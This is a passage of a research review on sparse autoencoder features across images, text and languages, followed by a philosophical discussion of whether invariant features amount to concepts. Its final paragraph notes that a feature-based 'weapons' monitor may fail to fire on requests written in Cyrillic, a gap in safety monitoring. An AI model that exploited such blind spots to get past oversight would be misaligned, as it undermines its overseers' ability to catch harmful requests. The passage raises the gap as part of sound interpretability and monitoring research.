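Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the cutoff that makes the autoencoder sparse. Suppose a surfboard feature typically scores 0.36 on captions about surfing and 0.30 on pictures of it, and a feature has to reach 0.33 to stay active. The feature will be active on the captions but not on the pictures. Counting only active features would therefore make a small difference in strength look like a complete failure to respond to the pictures.

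To find features that correspond across modalities, the researchers calculated a bridge score for every pair of features:

$$B_{ij} = \overline{f_i(x)\, f_j(y)} \;\times\; (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The left-hand factor is the product of feature $i$'s activity on picture $x$ and feature $j$'s activity on caption $y$, averaged over matching pairs. The right-hand factor measures how closely the two features' directions agree. A high score means the features tend to fire on matching inputs and point in similar directions. For instance, a picture feature for surfboards had strong links to a cluster of text features for related descriptions.

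These links show that single-modality features can still carry related content. But the activity factor is a plain average of products, so two features that are each active on many inputs can score high even if they are unrelated. A correlation would correct for this.

The researchers also trained five dictionaries of 4,096 features on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, changing only the random starting point, and matched features between dictionaries as closely as possible. The average similarity between matched directions was 0.16 overall, but 0.92 for the 512 most active features, which account for about 99% of all activity. Features for rare things such as yaks often made sense to people, but another training run might not produce them. The best-known examples of shared features, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, also represent specific, fairly rare things. A similar test on language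 model dictionaries would show whether such features reappear across training runs.

The proportion of a dictionary's features that are multimodal also depends partly on its training data. When the researchers varied the ratio of images to text from 5:1 to 1:5, the number of features for each modality changed with it, while the most active features stayed much the same.

### One concept, two directions

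The cutoff explains how one direction can seem to belong to a single modality. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proposes another cause: the embeddings contain different directions for the same concept.

They trained one dictionary on image embeddings alone and another on text embeddings alone, so that neither had to fit both kinds of embedding. They then ran both on captioned photographs and calculated how strongly each image feature's activity correlated with each text feature's. A high correlation suggests that two features represent the same thing. They also measured the cosine distance between the features' directions, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones.

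One image feature and one text feature both responded to baseball. Their activities had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine distance between their directions was 0.42 (an angle of about 55 degrees). For a pair that responded to policemen, the distance was 0.50. Across four CLIP-like models, feature pairs with higher correlations tended to have closer directions, but even pairs with correlations of at least 0.8 were typically still some distance apart. Larger versions of the models gave similar results.

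These distances need a baseline because even two dictionaries trained on the same embeddings can differ considerably, with a similarity of 0.16 between repeated runs. Getting that baseline would require training two image dictionaries, matching their features by correlation in the same way, and measuring the distance between the matched directions. If two image features for baseball were typically 0.3 apart, most of the 0.42 would be due to training separate dictionaries.

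Even a real difference in direction could have two explanations. Each direction might consist of a common baseball part plus a marker for images or text, in which case the model would represent the concept the same way in both modalities and only add where it came from. If these parts were at right angles to each other, a cosine of 0.58 would mean that the common part makes up 58% of each direction's squared length. Alternatively, the baseball parts themselves might differ. Subtracting the text direction from the image direction for many concepts could distinguish the two explanations, because a modality marker would give roughly the same difference every time.

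Lee and colleagues also prove that if there is a modality gap, at least one concept has a different direction in images than in text. The proof assumes that a picture and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, which could produce a gap even if every concept had the same direction in both.

### Why a large dictionary splits and a small one merges

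To show what an autoencoder does with two directions, Lee and colleagues describe a picture and its caption as sums over $n$ concepts:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, \phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, \psi_i$$

The number $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, and is zero for most concepts in any given picture. The unit vectors $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ are the concept's directions in images and in text. The proofs use a simplified autoencoder in which only the highest-scoring feature fires, and consider the limit in which concepts are so rare that two hardly ever occur together.

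If the dictionary has at least $2n$ features, it has room for every direction. The best solution is then to use the directions themselves as features:

$$W = [\,\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_n,\; \psi_1, \ldots, \psi_n,\; 0, \ldots, 0\,]$$

When a concept has different directions in two modalities, giving each direction its own feature makes the reconstruction error negligible, whereas representing both by one feature would always leave some error. The training loss doesn't reward using the same feature in both modalities, so a large enough dictionary will split every such concept into separate features.

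A dictionary with fewer than $2n$ features has to group some directions together. Call the $2n$ directions $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_{2n}$, and let $\mu_i$ be the average squared strength of direction $i$ when its concept is present. The best dictionary divides the directions into $m$ groups $A_1, \ldots, A_m$, one for each feature, so as to maximise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda_{\max}\!\left(\sum_{i \in A_j} \mu_i\, \theta_i \theta_i^{\top}\right)$$

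The symbol $\lambda_{\max}$ stands for a matrix's largest eigenvalue, which here equals the most signal energy that a single feature can capture from its group. For two equally strong directions with a positive cosine $\rho$, it is $1 + \rho$ out of a possible 2. Directions that are close together lose the least energy by sharing a feature, so they tend to end up in the same group regardless of what they mean.

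Suppose a dictionary has only two features to represent images and text about baseball and softball. Each sport's image and text directions have a cosine of 0.58, while the directions of the two sports within one modality have a cosine of 0.8. One feature per sport would capture $2 \times 1.58 = 3.16$ units of energy out of 4. One feature for images of either sport and one for text about either sport would capture $2 \times 1.8 = 3.6$. The second dictionary reconstructs the embeddings better, but each of its features covers both sports in only one modality. Making a dictionary smaller therefore does not reliably produce features shared across modalities.

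The relevant count is the number of features in use, which can be much smaller than the dictionary's nominal size, as the many inactive features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary suggest.

Lee and colleagues tested the theory on artificial embeddings whose directions they had chosen. A dictionary trained on both modalities still merged many image and text directions when these were close but not identical. According to the theory, it had more than enough room to keep them separate, with 8,192 features for 3,072 directions. Training does not always find the best solution, so a merged feature can appear even in a large dictionary.

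### A single concept, step by step

The simplest case has one concept whose image and text directions have a cosine of 0.5, which means that they are 60 degrees apart. Two separate features reconstruct both perfectly. The best merged feature lies halfway between them:

$$w = \frac{\phi + \psi}{\lVert \phi + \psi \rVert}, \qquad w \cdot \phi = w \cdot \psi = \sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.5}{2}} \approx 0.87$$

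The merged feature is 30 degrees from each direction, so it captures $0.87^2$, or 75%, of the signal energy in each modality.

Ordinary training would keep the two features separate, since that leaves no error. Some researchers therefore add an alignment penalty, a term that makes the loss higher when a picture and its caption activate different features. One version, the Iso-Energy loss, subtracts $\lambda$ times the product of each feature's activities on the picture and on the caption. The total loss, in units of the concept's average squared strength, is then:

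| | Reconstruction error | Alignment term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate features | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One merged feature | 0.25 + 0.25 | −0.75λ | 0.5 − 0.75λ |

The merged feature wins once $0.75\lambda$ exceeds 0.5, which happens when $\lambda$ passes 0.67. For any positive cosine $\rho$, the threshold is

$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{2(1 - \rho)}{1 + \rho}$$

For the baseball pair, with a cosine of 0.58, it would be about 0.53, and the merged feature would lose 21% of the energy. A second penalty, the group-sparse loss, also forces a merger at a certain weight. If the weight is too high, the loss is lowest when neither modality activates the feature.

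In this example, the researcher's choice of $\lambda$ changes the number of features from two to one, even though the embeddings stay the same. Shared features in a dictionary trained with a strong alignment penalty are therefore weak evidence that the model shares them. But two separate features would also be misleading here, because a count of features can only show the representations as the same or different. Their cosine of 0.5 means that they have a lot in common, since two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would have a cosine close to 0.

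### Matching separate dictionaries

Lee and colleagues propose keeping the two dictionaries separate and matching their features afterwards. An algorithm pairs each image feature with one text feature so that the total correlation over captioned pictures is as high as possible. The researchers then renumber the text features so that each pair shares a number. This doesn't change any feature's direction, so the reconstruction is as good as before.

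They tested this on CLIP, with dictionaries trained on about 2.8 million captioned images. For each picture, they looked for the caption with the most similar feature activity, and for each caption, the most similar picture. They also used feature activity to classify ImageNet images. All the methods had the same total number of parameters.

| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Right caption ranked first | Right picture ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
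|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, Iso-Energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared, group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate, before matching | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate, after matching | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

The two bottom rows describe the same features before and after matching. Before matching, feature 1,000 in one dictionary has no connection with feature 1,000 in the other, and retrieval fails completely. After matching, retrieval works more than twice as well as with any shared dictionary. The image and text features already corresponded before matching, but comparing feature numbers could not reveal this. The group-sparse loss gave slightly better classification of ImageNet pictures but the worst reconstruction. Matching had a smaller advantage in retrieval when the researchers allowed 64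 active features instead of 32.

Matched features were also better for steering. The researchers found the text feature most associated with an object, then added the direction of the matching image feature to embeddings of pictures without that object. The pictures closest to the changed embeddings contained the object more consistently than they did with the other methods.

However, the matching pairs features whose subjects tend to occur together. An image feature for baseball players and a text feature for the word "bat" represent different things, but they would be highly correlated, and pairing them would help retrieval. The retrieval results therefore show that the matches are useful, but not that paired features mean the same thing. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that matching by correlation may be less accurate when captions fit their images poorly.

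### Other dictionaries, other verdicts

If the modality split depends partly on the autoencoder, a different kind of autoencoder should find a different amount of sharing. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tests one based on matching pursuit. Its encoder selects the feature that best fits the embedding, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains, whereas an ordinary encoder scores all features at once.

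Ordinary autoencoders again gave modality scores close to 0 and 1 on CLIP embeddings of captioned photographs. Matching pursuit spread the scores much more evenly, and many of its features were active on both images and text. Costa and colleagues suggest that the early steps of matching pursuit remove whatever is specific to images or text, leaving the shared content for later steps. This would fit the idea that embeddings combine a common part with a modality marker.

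A modality score of 0.5 means only that a feature is equally active on images and text. A feature that fires equally on pictures of dogs and captions about trains would also score 0.5. To show that a concept is shared, you also have to compare what activates the feature in each modality.

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) made this comparison in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. They divided each image into regions of nearby patches that attend to one another. Their structured autoencoder has two extra penalties, applied only to images, which encourage each feature to fire in few regions and each region to use few features. Language models then described what activated each feature in images and in text, and judged whether the two descriptions were consistent.

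The table compares ordinary and structured dictionaries at four layers. The two right-hand columns show the share of all describable features that respond to both modalities in a consistent way, which is the product of the other figures.

| Layer | Respond to both: ordinary | Structured | Consistent among these: ordinary | Structured | Consistent among all: ordinary | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
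| 5 | 77% | 72% | 29% | 34% | 23% | 24% |
| 10 | 77% | 48% | 33% | 37% | 25% | 18% |
| 15 | 68% | 40% | 32% | 35% | 22% | 14% |
| 20 | 66% | 55% | 31% | 32% | 20% | 18% |

The structured dictionaries made multimodal features more consistent at every layer, as Liao and colleagues intended, but they also had fewer of these features. Beyond layer 5, the drop in number outweighed the gain in consistency, so the total share of consistent multimodal features fell. The structured dictionaries therefore appear to increase or reduce sharing depending on which percentage one reports.

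In both kinds of dictionary, about two thirds of the features that respond to images and text have inconsistent descriptions. One feature in the structured dictionary fires on pictures of pugs and on the word "umpire". The researchers class it as an image feature, but it would count as shared if the only requirement were some activity in each modality. The feature may combine unrelated directions, as the theory predicts for small dictionaries, or its activity on text may be noise.

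### Dictionaries for many languages

Dictionary choices also affect studies of language. Most open dictionaries are trained on mainly English text. To test how much this matters, *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) trained two sets of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, one on English Wikipedia and the other on equal amounts of Wikipedia text from each of 21 languages. Both sets used the same architecture, number of training steps and total amount of text.

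The researchers used each dictionary to steer the models from one output language to another during translation and summarisation. In Gemma-2-9B, the multilingual dictionaries gave better results on every measure, including how often the output was in the intended language and how well it kept the content. The gains in Llama were smaller. The researchers conclude that multilingual training strengthens the representation of what languages share while keeping their differences clearer. The steering results support this only indirectly, because better features for individual languages could be enough to improve steering.

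A comparison with LlamaScope, an existing set of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, provides more direct evidence. For each language, the researchers calculated a vector that distinguishes it from the others, then measured how much these vectors had in common. At every layer, the languages were harder to separate in LlamaScope's features than in the model's own activity. The researchers attribute this to the mostly English training data and the design of the autoencoder. A dictionary of this kind can make languages look more alike than they are in the model.

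Bogdanov and Huang took the opposite approach and designed dictionaries to be invariant across languages. They used their swap test, in which overwriting shared features with values from another language should disturb the output as little as possible. The effect depended on how much an ordinary dictionary already shared:

| Features shared in the ordinary dictionary | Comparisons | How often the invariant dictionary did better (95% interval) |
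|---|---|---|
| Less than 15% | 37 | 33–64% |
| 15–60% | 24 | 64–93% |
| More than 60% | 17 | 1–27% |

Training the dictionary for invariance helped when sharing was moderate and usually did harm when sharing was already high, as it was for Gemma in this study. So this training does not reliably make features more interchangeable.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting can also make a concept look less shared than it is, even if the model represents it along a single direction. In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several narrower features in a larger one. A feature for mice might split into separate features for laboratory mice, mice as pests and computer mice. Some splits could follow surface form, with one feature for mice in Latin script and another for mice in Cyrillic.

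This kind of splitting lowers the measured overlap. In the earlier example of two sentences with 15 active features each, 8 of them shared, suppose that 2 of the shared features split by language. Each sentence still has 15 active features, but they now share only 6, so the Jaccard overlap falls from 8/22 (0.36) to 6/24 (0.25). This may be one reason Karne found lower overlaps with larger dictionaries.

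In absorption, a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over its job. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose that text about mice produces two perpendicular directions of length 1 in the model's activity, $a$ for animals and $m$ for what is particular to mice. With a separate feature for each, the penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$. With a single feature along $a + m$, the reconstruction is the same, but the penalty is only

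$$\lVert a + m \rVert = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

Training therefore favours a mouse feature that includes the animal direction. The animal feature then fires on cows and horses but not on mice, although the model still represents mice as animals.

Costa and colleagues observed absorption in an artificial test with 11 general concepts, three of which had three more specific concepts each. Two common kinds of autoencoder absorbed the general concepts into the specific ones. A third kind, trained with an objective meant for such hierarchies, avoided this but distorted the relations between specific concepts. Matching pursuit recovered the whole structure as long as related concepts were not too similar.

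Either effect could explain misses such as the "mice" feature's failure to fire on a Serbian Cyrillic sentence. If the concept had split by script, a second mouse feature would fire instead. Karne mentions a more general feature as a possible substitute, which could be a case of absorption if its direction includes part of what the "mice" feature normally represents. In either case the miss would be false, because the model's activity would still contain the concept. A dictionary probably has to be trained on a good deal of Serbian to develop such specific features, so these explanations are more plausible for widely used languages.

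### From embeddings to language models

Lee and colleagues studied only models that produce one embedding per picture or caption, and they list vision-language models such as LLaVA as future work. Applying their results to a language model's layers is therefore an inference. The mathematics would apply to English and Korean if a concept had a different direction in each, but the distances they measured might not, because CLIP has separate networks for images and text, whereas a language model processes all languages with the same weights.

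Most features in ordinary dictionaries for Qwen2.5-VL respond to both images and text, which also suggests a weaker split. However, Papadimitriou and colleagues compare the amount of activity in each modality, while Liao and colleagues count a feature as multimodal if a language model could describe its examples from both.

The theory also limits what we can conclude from the finding that a dictionary trained only on text responds to photographs. If a concept's image direction had a cosine of 0.58 with its text direction, a photograph would still activate the text feature at up to 58% of full strength. The response therefore shows that the two directions are similar, but they may not be identical.

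### Checks for an experimenter

When a feature fails to fire on one version of a concept, the simplest check is to look at its score before the cutoff. If the score is just below the threshold in Cyrillic and just above it in Latin script, the feature responds to both, but slightly less strongly to Cyrillic. A second check is to look for a substitute, a feature that fires only on the missed version and whose direction is close to that of the feature that didn't fire. If removing the substitute's contribution also removes the concept's effect on the output, the miss was probably due to splitting or absorption.

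To test whether a feature that appears to be shared is an artifact of the dictionary, one can train a separate dictionary on each language or modality, match the features by correlation, and compare their directions. Two dictionaries trained on the same language provide a baseline. Someone who does not know which examples belong together should also describe what activates the feature in each language or modality. Without this check, a feature that responds to unrelated things, such as pugs and umpires, could be mistaken for a single concept.

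Repeating the analysis with other dictionaries shows how much the result depends on the dictionary used. It is useful to vary the random starting point, the number of features, the type of autoencoder and the mixture of languages in the training text. This check matters most for results about a single named feature, because rare features are the least likely to reappear in another dictionary.

It is also important to know how much of the activity the dictionary misses in each form. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) measures this as

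$$1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

and points out that changing features cannot affect the part the dictionary fails to rebuild. A reconstruction that explains 65% of the variance scores only about 0.41 on this measure, if the activity averages to zero. If the score is much lower for Korean than for English, a Korean miss may simply reflect a poor reconstruction.

Finally, one can compare the languages without using the dictionary, by computing a direction for the concept in each language. This direction is the model's average activity on text about the concept minus its average activity on other text. If the directions agree closely but the dictionary uses different features, the dictionary has probably split the concept. If the directions differ clearly but a single feature fires in both languages, the dictionary has probably merged them.

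## What invariance shows about concepts

Suppose a feature passes every check on the dictionary. It fires on sentences about bridges in English, Korean and Greek and on photographs of bridges, and it reappears when researchers retrain the autoencoder. One could still doubt that the model has the concept of a bridge. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about the closely related question of what makes a brain state represent dogs rather than whatever happens to trigger it.

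### The argument and its gap

Researchers who report shared features seldom spell out how invariance supports a claim about concepts. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The feature fires on the same content in every surface form tested.
2. No surface pattern occurs in all of these forms.
3. So the feature responds to something other than surface patterns.
4. The only other thing the forms have in common is their content.
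5. So the feature represents that content, and the model has the concept.

The claim that the feature fires on every form has to be tested, and for many features it holds only approximately. In Karne's tests, features that had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence often did not fire on the Serbian one. The dictionary may also have merged two directions into one feature.

The claim that the forms share no surface pattern is easier to defend, because Greek letters, Korean letters and pixels have none in common as long as researchers exclude loanwords and photographs with legible writing.

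But it does not follow that surface patterns play no part. If $s$ stands for a form and $p$ for a surface pattern, the evidence rules out

$$\exists p\, \forall s:\ p \text{ occurs in } s$$

which would mean that one pattern occurs in all the forms. It does not rule out

$$\forall s\, \exists p:\ p \text{ occurs in } s \text{ and makes the feature fire}$$

which means that each form contains some trigger, possibly a different one each time, such as a word in one and a shape in another.

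The forms may also have more than one content in common. A sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge is also about a bridge, a landmark and San Francisco. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that features can amount to a kind of conceptual understanding. They accept that responding to the Golden Gate Bridge does not by itself show whether a feature represents that bridge, bridges in general or famous landmarks. To tell these apart, they rely on the feature's specificity, which Templeton and colleagues found to be high for strong activations but lower for weak ones. The feature's content is therefore fairly clear when it is strongly active and less clear when it is weakly active.

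### A detector with a learned list

The main rival explanation is that the feature detects any item on a learned list of words and images. A model could learn such a list from the many glossaries, translated web pages and captioned photographs in its training data. French text continues after *pont* much as English text continues after "bridge", so a model could learn to treat both words alike without representing anything else about bridges. *SAGE* (2025), which proposes a new way of labelling features, notes that some features respond to several distinct patterns, which the usual labelling methods fail to account for.

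Part of what any speaker knows is also a list. Nothing about bridges explains why the Russian word for one is *most*, so a learner has to memorise it. The two explanations therefore agree about ordinary names. They differ on inputs that a model could not have memorised, and several results from earlier experiments concern such inputs:

| Result | Would a fixed list produce it? | Would a concept produce it? |
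|---|---|---|
| The bridge feature fires in many languages and on photographs | Yes | Yes |
| Features miss more often in rarer forms of text | Yes | Only if the model recognises rare forms less well |
| The code error feature ignores "rihgt" in walking directions | No | Yes |
| The addition feature fires on "bar" only when the code makes "bar" add | No | Yes |
| The eyes feature fires on @ only after part of a face | No | Yes |

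The result for "bar" is the hardest to explain with a list, because the name has no fixed connection with addition. The model has to infer what the name stands for from the code.

The evidence for the bridge feature is weaker. Beckmann and Queloz mention that it responds to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", but this phrase contains both "bridge" and an abbreviation for the city. Templeton and colleagues also found a feature that responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. Physicists also call wormholes Einstein–Rosen bridges, and popular accounts describe them as tunnels, so shared vocabulary could explain why the feature responds to them.

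A list is a real alternative to a concept only if its items are fixed. With enough conditions added to its items, such as counting @ as an eye if an outline of a head comes before it, a list could fit any result. But a short set of conditions that covers an unlimited number of new cases is a rule, and the ability to apply such a rule is much of what people mean by having a concept. The evidence counts strongly against a fixed list for the addition feature, but a fixed list could still explain the bridge feature.

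A list of triggers also describes only what activates a feature. Even if a model learned several hundred triggers one by one, they could all lead to a state that later layers use in the same way. When researchers inserted features from an English prompt into Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model gave suitable answers in French and Chinese, which a list of triggers alone would not explain.

### What makes a state mean "bridge"

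The choice between a concept and a list is a version of the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous in the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains it with a brain state that dogs usually cause, but that a fox in poor light may also cause. If a state means whatever causes it, this one means "dog or fox", and a person who is in that state because of a fox has made no mistake. We would like to say instead that the state means "dog" and that the person is mistaken. Similarly, a feature that fires on words for bridges and on pictures of them could mean "bridge" or "bridge-word or bridge-picture".

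Causes also form chains. Light from a dog produces a pattern on the retina, which leads to a brain state, so the state could be about the dog or the pattern. For a language model, the chain might run from a bridge to a writer to a text to tokens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out that the problem can arise without a mistake. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of a dog without believing anything false. Most of a language model's input is like this, because it mentions things that are not present.

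One answer is that an internal state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. A thermometer's mercury column responds to both temperature and air pressure, but it indicates temperature because people use it for that. In animals, natural selection or learning could give a brain state the function of indicating dogs. Beckmann and Queloz apply this idea to language models, whose training keeps internal states that improve predictions. It would then be an error for a feature to fire on something it doesn't have the function of indicating, as when a mouth feature fires on a drawing of a dog's collar.

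Fodor objected that learning does not settle which function a state has acquired. Suppose a student learns to recognise dogs and, just after training ends, takes a fox for a dog. The same fox would have fooled the student just before training ended, so the student may have been learning to recognise "dog or fox" all along. Similarly, the mouth feature would probably have fired on the collar during training. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also argues that appealing to learning does not establish that misrepresentation is possible.

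Fodor's own answer was that a state means "dog" if dogs cause it and everything else that causes it does so only because dogs do. Foxes cause the state because they look like dogs, but dogs would cause it even if foxes didn't. The Stanford entry describes a difficulty with this answer when several routes lead to the same state. Breaking the link from the sight of a dog need not break the link from its bark, so there may be no single link that the others depend on. The same difficulty would arise for a feature with separate routes from English, Korean and photographs. Steering adds another difficulty, because researchers can activate a bridge feature directly, as electrodes could activate a brain state, whether or not bridges normally activate it.

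In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson defends an answer by the philosopher Fred Dretske that treats these separate routes as an advantage. Suppose a kangaroo rat has one internal state that either the sight or the sound of a rattlesnake can activate. The snake is the obvious candidate for what the state is about, since the state isn't specific to either the sight or the sound.

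Dretske answers the objection that the state could still mean "snake-sight or snake-sound" by pointing out that some animals can learn new signs. If the rat learns that a certain smell also means a rattlesnake, the smell will activate the same state. The set of triggers is then open-ended, so no fixed list can give the state's lasting meaning. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, offers a competing solution, on which a state represents the least disjunctive of its normal causes. Garson considers this rule ad hoc, though Schulte defended it in a 2022 reply.

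Dretske's reply suggests an experiment. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, but a prompt can introduce a new name, as when the code defined "bar" to add. Researchers could tell a model in Korean that villagers call their bridge by an invented word, then check whether the bridge feature fires when the word appears in a later sentence. That sentence would need to contain no other clues to a bridge, and researchers would need to compare the result with a prompt in which the same word names a boat. If only the first prompt activated the feature, a fixed list could not explain the result.

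This would not show whether the feature is about bridges or about what people describe as bridges. The difference may not matter much for interpreting text, because we would want the feature to fire on a fictional bridge too.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply Fodor's problem to claims that different models increasingly represent the world in the same way. They argue that similar patterns of activity can represent different things, depending on what the rest of the system does with them. They cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that much of the reported similarity disappeared after correcting for the greater number of chances larger models have to match by accident. The same concern applies to reports that larger models share more features across languages, but Karne found that the overlap between unrelated sentences fell as the models grew,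 which partly addresses it.

### A comparison with perception

Human vision also produces the same response to very different inputs. When someone walks around a square table, its image on the retina keeps changing shape, but the table still looks square. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy. It also applies to size. For a small object,

$$w \approx d\,\alpha$$

where $w$ is its width, $d$ its distance and $\alpha$ the angle it fills in the field of view, in radians. A 2-centimetre insect at 20 centimetres and a 4-centimetre insect at 40 centimetres both fill an angle of 0.1, so the angle alone cannot tell an animal which one is larger. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, cite research showing that frogs respond to the real size of objects and not to the size of the image on the retina.

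Constancy is central to the philosopher Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge regards constancies as certainly sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary. A creature with constancies can represent an object in its surroundings and be right or wrong about it, whereas a creature that only registers light on its skin responds to its own stimulation.

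A feature that fires on the same content in many forms resembles perceptual constancy, but differs in three ways. Constancy mechanisms exploit regular relations, such as the one between size, distance and angle, so they work for objects the animal has never seen. No such relation converts "bridge" into its Korean equivalent. Constancies also usually operate within one sense, as Garson notes, whereas the best-known features respond to both text and images. Finally, Burge does not count perceptual categories as concepts. Concepts can take part in thoughts that do not depend on anything present, such as the thought that cats are mammals. Even a perfect analogy with constancy would therefore support a claim about perception, not concepts.

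The two Serbian scripts come closest to a constancy, because fixed rules convert one into the other. If a model had learned these rules and knew a rare word in Latin script, it could recognise the word as reliably in Cyrillic. A model that had instead learned pairs of spellings would do worse on rare words. Comparing the gap in recognition between the scripts for common and rare words would help show whether Gemma has learned the rules or the pairs.

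Adams and Maher deny that constancy is enough even for perception. They see no reason why responding to a distant object should count as representation when responding to a nearby one does not. They also argue that a system represents things in its own right only if it can change its behaviour when it gets them wrong. A window that should be shut cannot correct itself, so someone else has to hold it to that standard. A feature in a deployed model may be similar, because the weights that determine when it fires do not change after an error. Beckmann and Queloz would reply that training already gave the feature a standard of correctness.

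Human perceptual constancy is also imperfect. What people perceive often falls between an object's real properties and the stimulus that reaches the eye, which psychologists call under-constancy. Similarly, a feature that responds more weakly to Korean than to English may still represent the same thing in both.

### From tracking to having a concept

A smoke alarm tracks smoke but has no concept of it. Philosophers have proposed theories of what more is needed to have a concept. Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, which requires that a thinker be able to recombine concepts freely. Someone who can think that the bridge is old and that the tower is tall must also be able to think that the bridge is tall.

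Some intervention experiments come closer to showing this ability than a feature's firing in many languages does. Researchers could separately swap the operation, the word or the output language in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the model combined the new part with the rest of the task. But these experiments covered only a few single-word answers, and Evans's constraint concerns whole thoughts. Llama 3.1 70B also failed to combine some pairs of facts in Korean, even though it could state each fact in Korean and combine them in English. People sometimes fail to combine facts they know too, but the model's failure depended on the language, which suggests that its ability to recombine is uneven.

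Another view holds that a concept is defined by its role in inference. Having the concept of a bridge would then involve concluding that a bridge spans something and that people can usually cross it. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) describes an example from Anthropic's attribution graphs. When a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for capitals and states lead to one for Texas, and these together promote "Austin". The prompt never names Texas, so the Texas feature does more than register a mention of the state. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly holds that features get their meaning from the causal chains they take part in.

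If a feature's role determines which concept it represents, researchers should compare what the feature does in each language as well as when it fires. In the antonym task, the number of features with enough influence in all three languages would then matter more than the larger number active in all three.

Grindrod defends the broader claim that a word's meaning depends on its relations to many other words. On this view, two models can represent the same meaning in quite different spaces if the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. Sparse autoencoders suggest an alternative, in which the meaning of "king" combines features such as "masculine" and "royal". Grindrod thinks the relational view can still be true even if models have such features. If the relational view is right, a feature that fires on both "bridge" and its Korean equivalent is limited evidence that the two words mean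 the same thing, because their relations to other words could still differ.

### Criteria for representation in a network

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a much lower standard that many studies with probes assume. In its strong form, a model represents a property if and only if a classifier can consistently predict that property from the model's activity. This standard does not require the model to use the information. The grammar classifiers that Brinkmann and colleagues trained could not show such use either.

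In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed stricter criteria for when a model's internal activity represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform a task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. Under these criteria, a representation is always relative to a task, so a feature might represent number when a model chooses a verb but not when it translates a noun.

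*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that including the task in the criteria for representation makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. It also drops the requirement that misrepresentation be possible, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain behaviour. Beckmann and Queloz draw on related work that requires a feature to help cause the model's behaviour and to help explain its success.

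The dispute over tasks matters for invariant features. In Llama and Qwen models, the attention heads that stayed most alike across formats were mostly not the ones that drove the answers. Saying without qualification that the invariant heads represent "antonym" suggests that the model relies on them whenever it gives an antonym. Stating the task avoids this suggestion. A more general claim is reasonable once researchers have found that a feature plays the same causal role in several tasks.

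Beckmann and Queloz consider the causal requirement met for the bridge feature, because steering with it changed what Claude wrote. But the steering raised the feature far above its natural range, so the result does not show that Claude relies on it at normal strength. Removing the feature while Claude answers questions about the bridge, ideally in several languages, would test this. Another experiment, which found that removing features for California and Los Angeles affected the answer "Sacramento", is closer to what the requirement calls for.

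Their conclusion about "understanding" is modest. They claim that features can do part of what human concepts do, by connecting different descriptions of the same thing, and they accept that models also use simpler mechanisms. A feature could therefore act like a concept in common languages but do so much less reliably in rare forms of text. Their statement that the bridge feature activates "reliably" across references is still a weakness, because Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check of its sensitivity.

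### When a miss counts against a concept

Someone who reads Cyrillic poorly may not recognise the written Serbian word for mice but still have the concept of a mouse. They would understand a Serbian sentence about mice if someone read it aloud. Similarly, a feature for mice might fail to fire on a Cyrillic sentence because the model doesn't recognise the words, and the model might represent mice well if it did.

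This defence needs independent evidence, because otherwise it could excuse any miss. We know that the poor reader has the concept because they can talk about mice, point to them and understand the spoken sentence. For the model, researchers could ask which animals the Cyrillic sentence mentions, and could also supply the Latin version as help:

- If the model answers correctly without help and the feature stays silent throughout, the model recognised the word, but this feature was not necessary for the answer.
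- If the model answers correctly only with the Latin version, and the feature then fires, the problem was probably recognition.
- If the model cannot answer even with help, the cause may be deeper, although it could also have misunderstood the question.

The distinction matters less when someone uses a feature to monitor a model. Suppose a company raises an alarm whenever a feature labelled "weapons" fires. If the feature does not fire on a request for weapons written in Cyrillic, the company gets no alarm, even if the model has the concept of a weapon.

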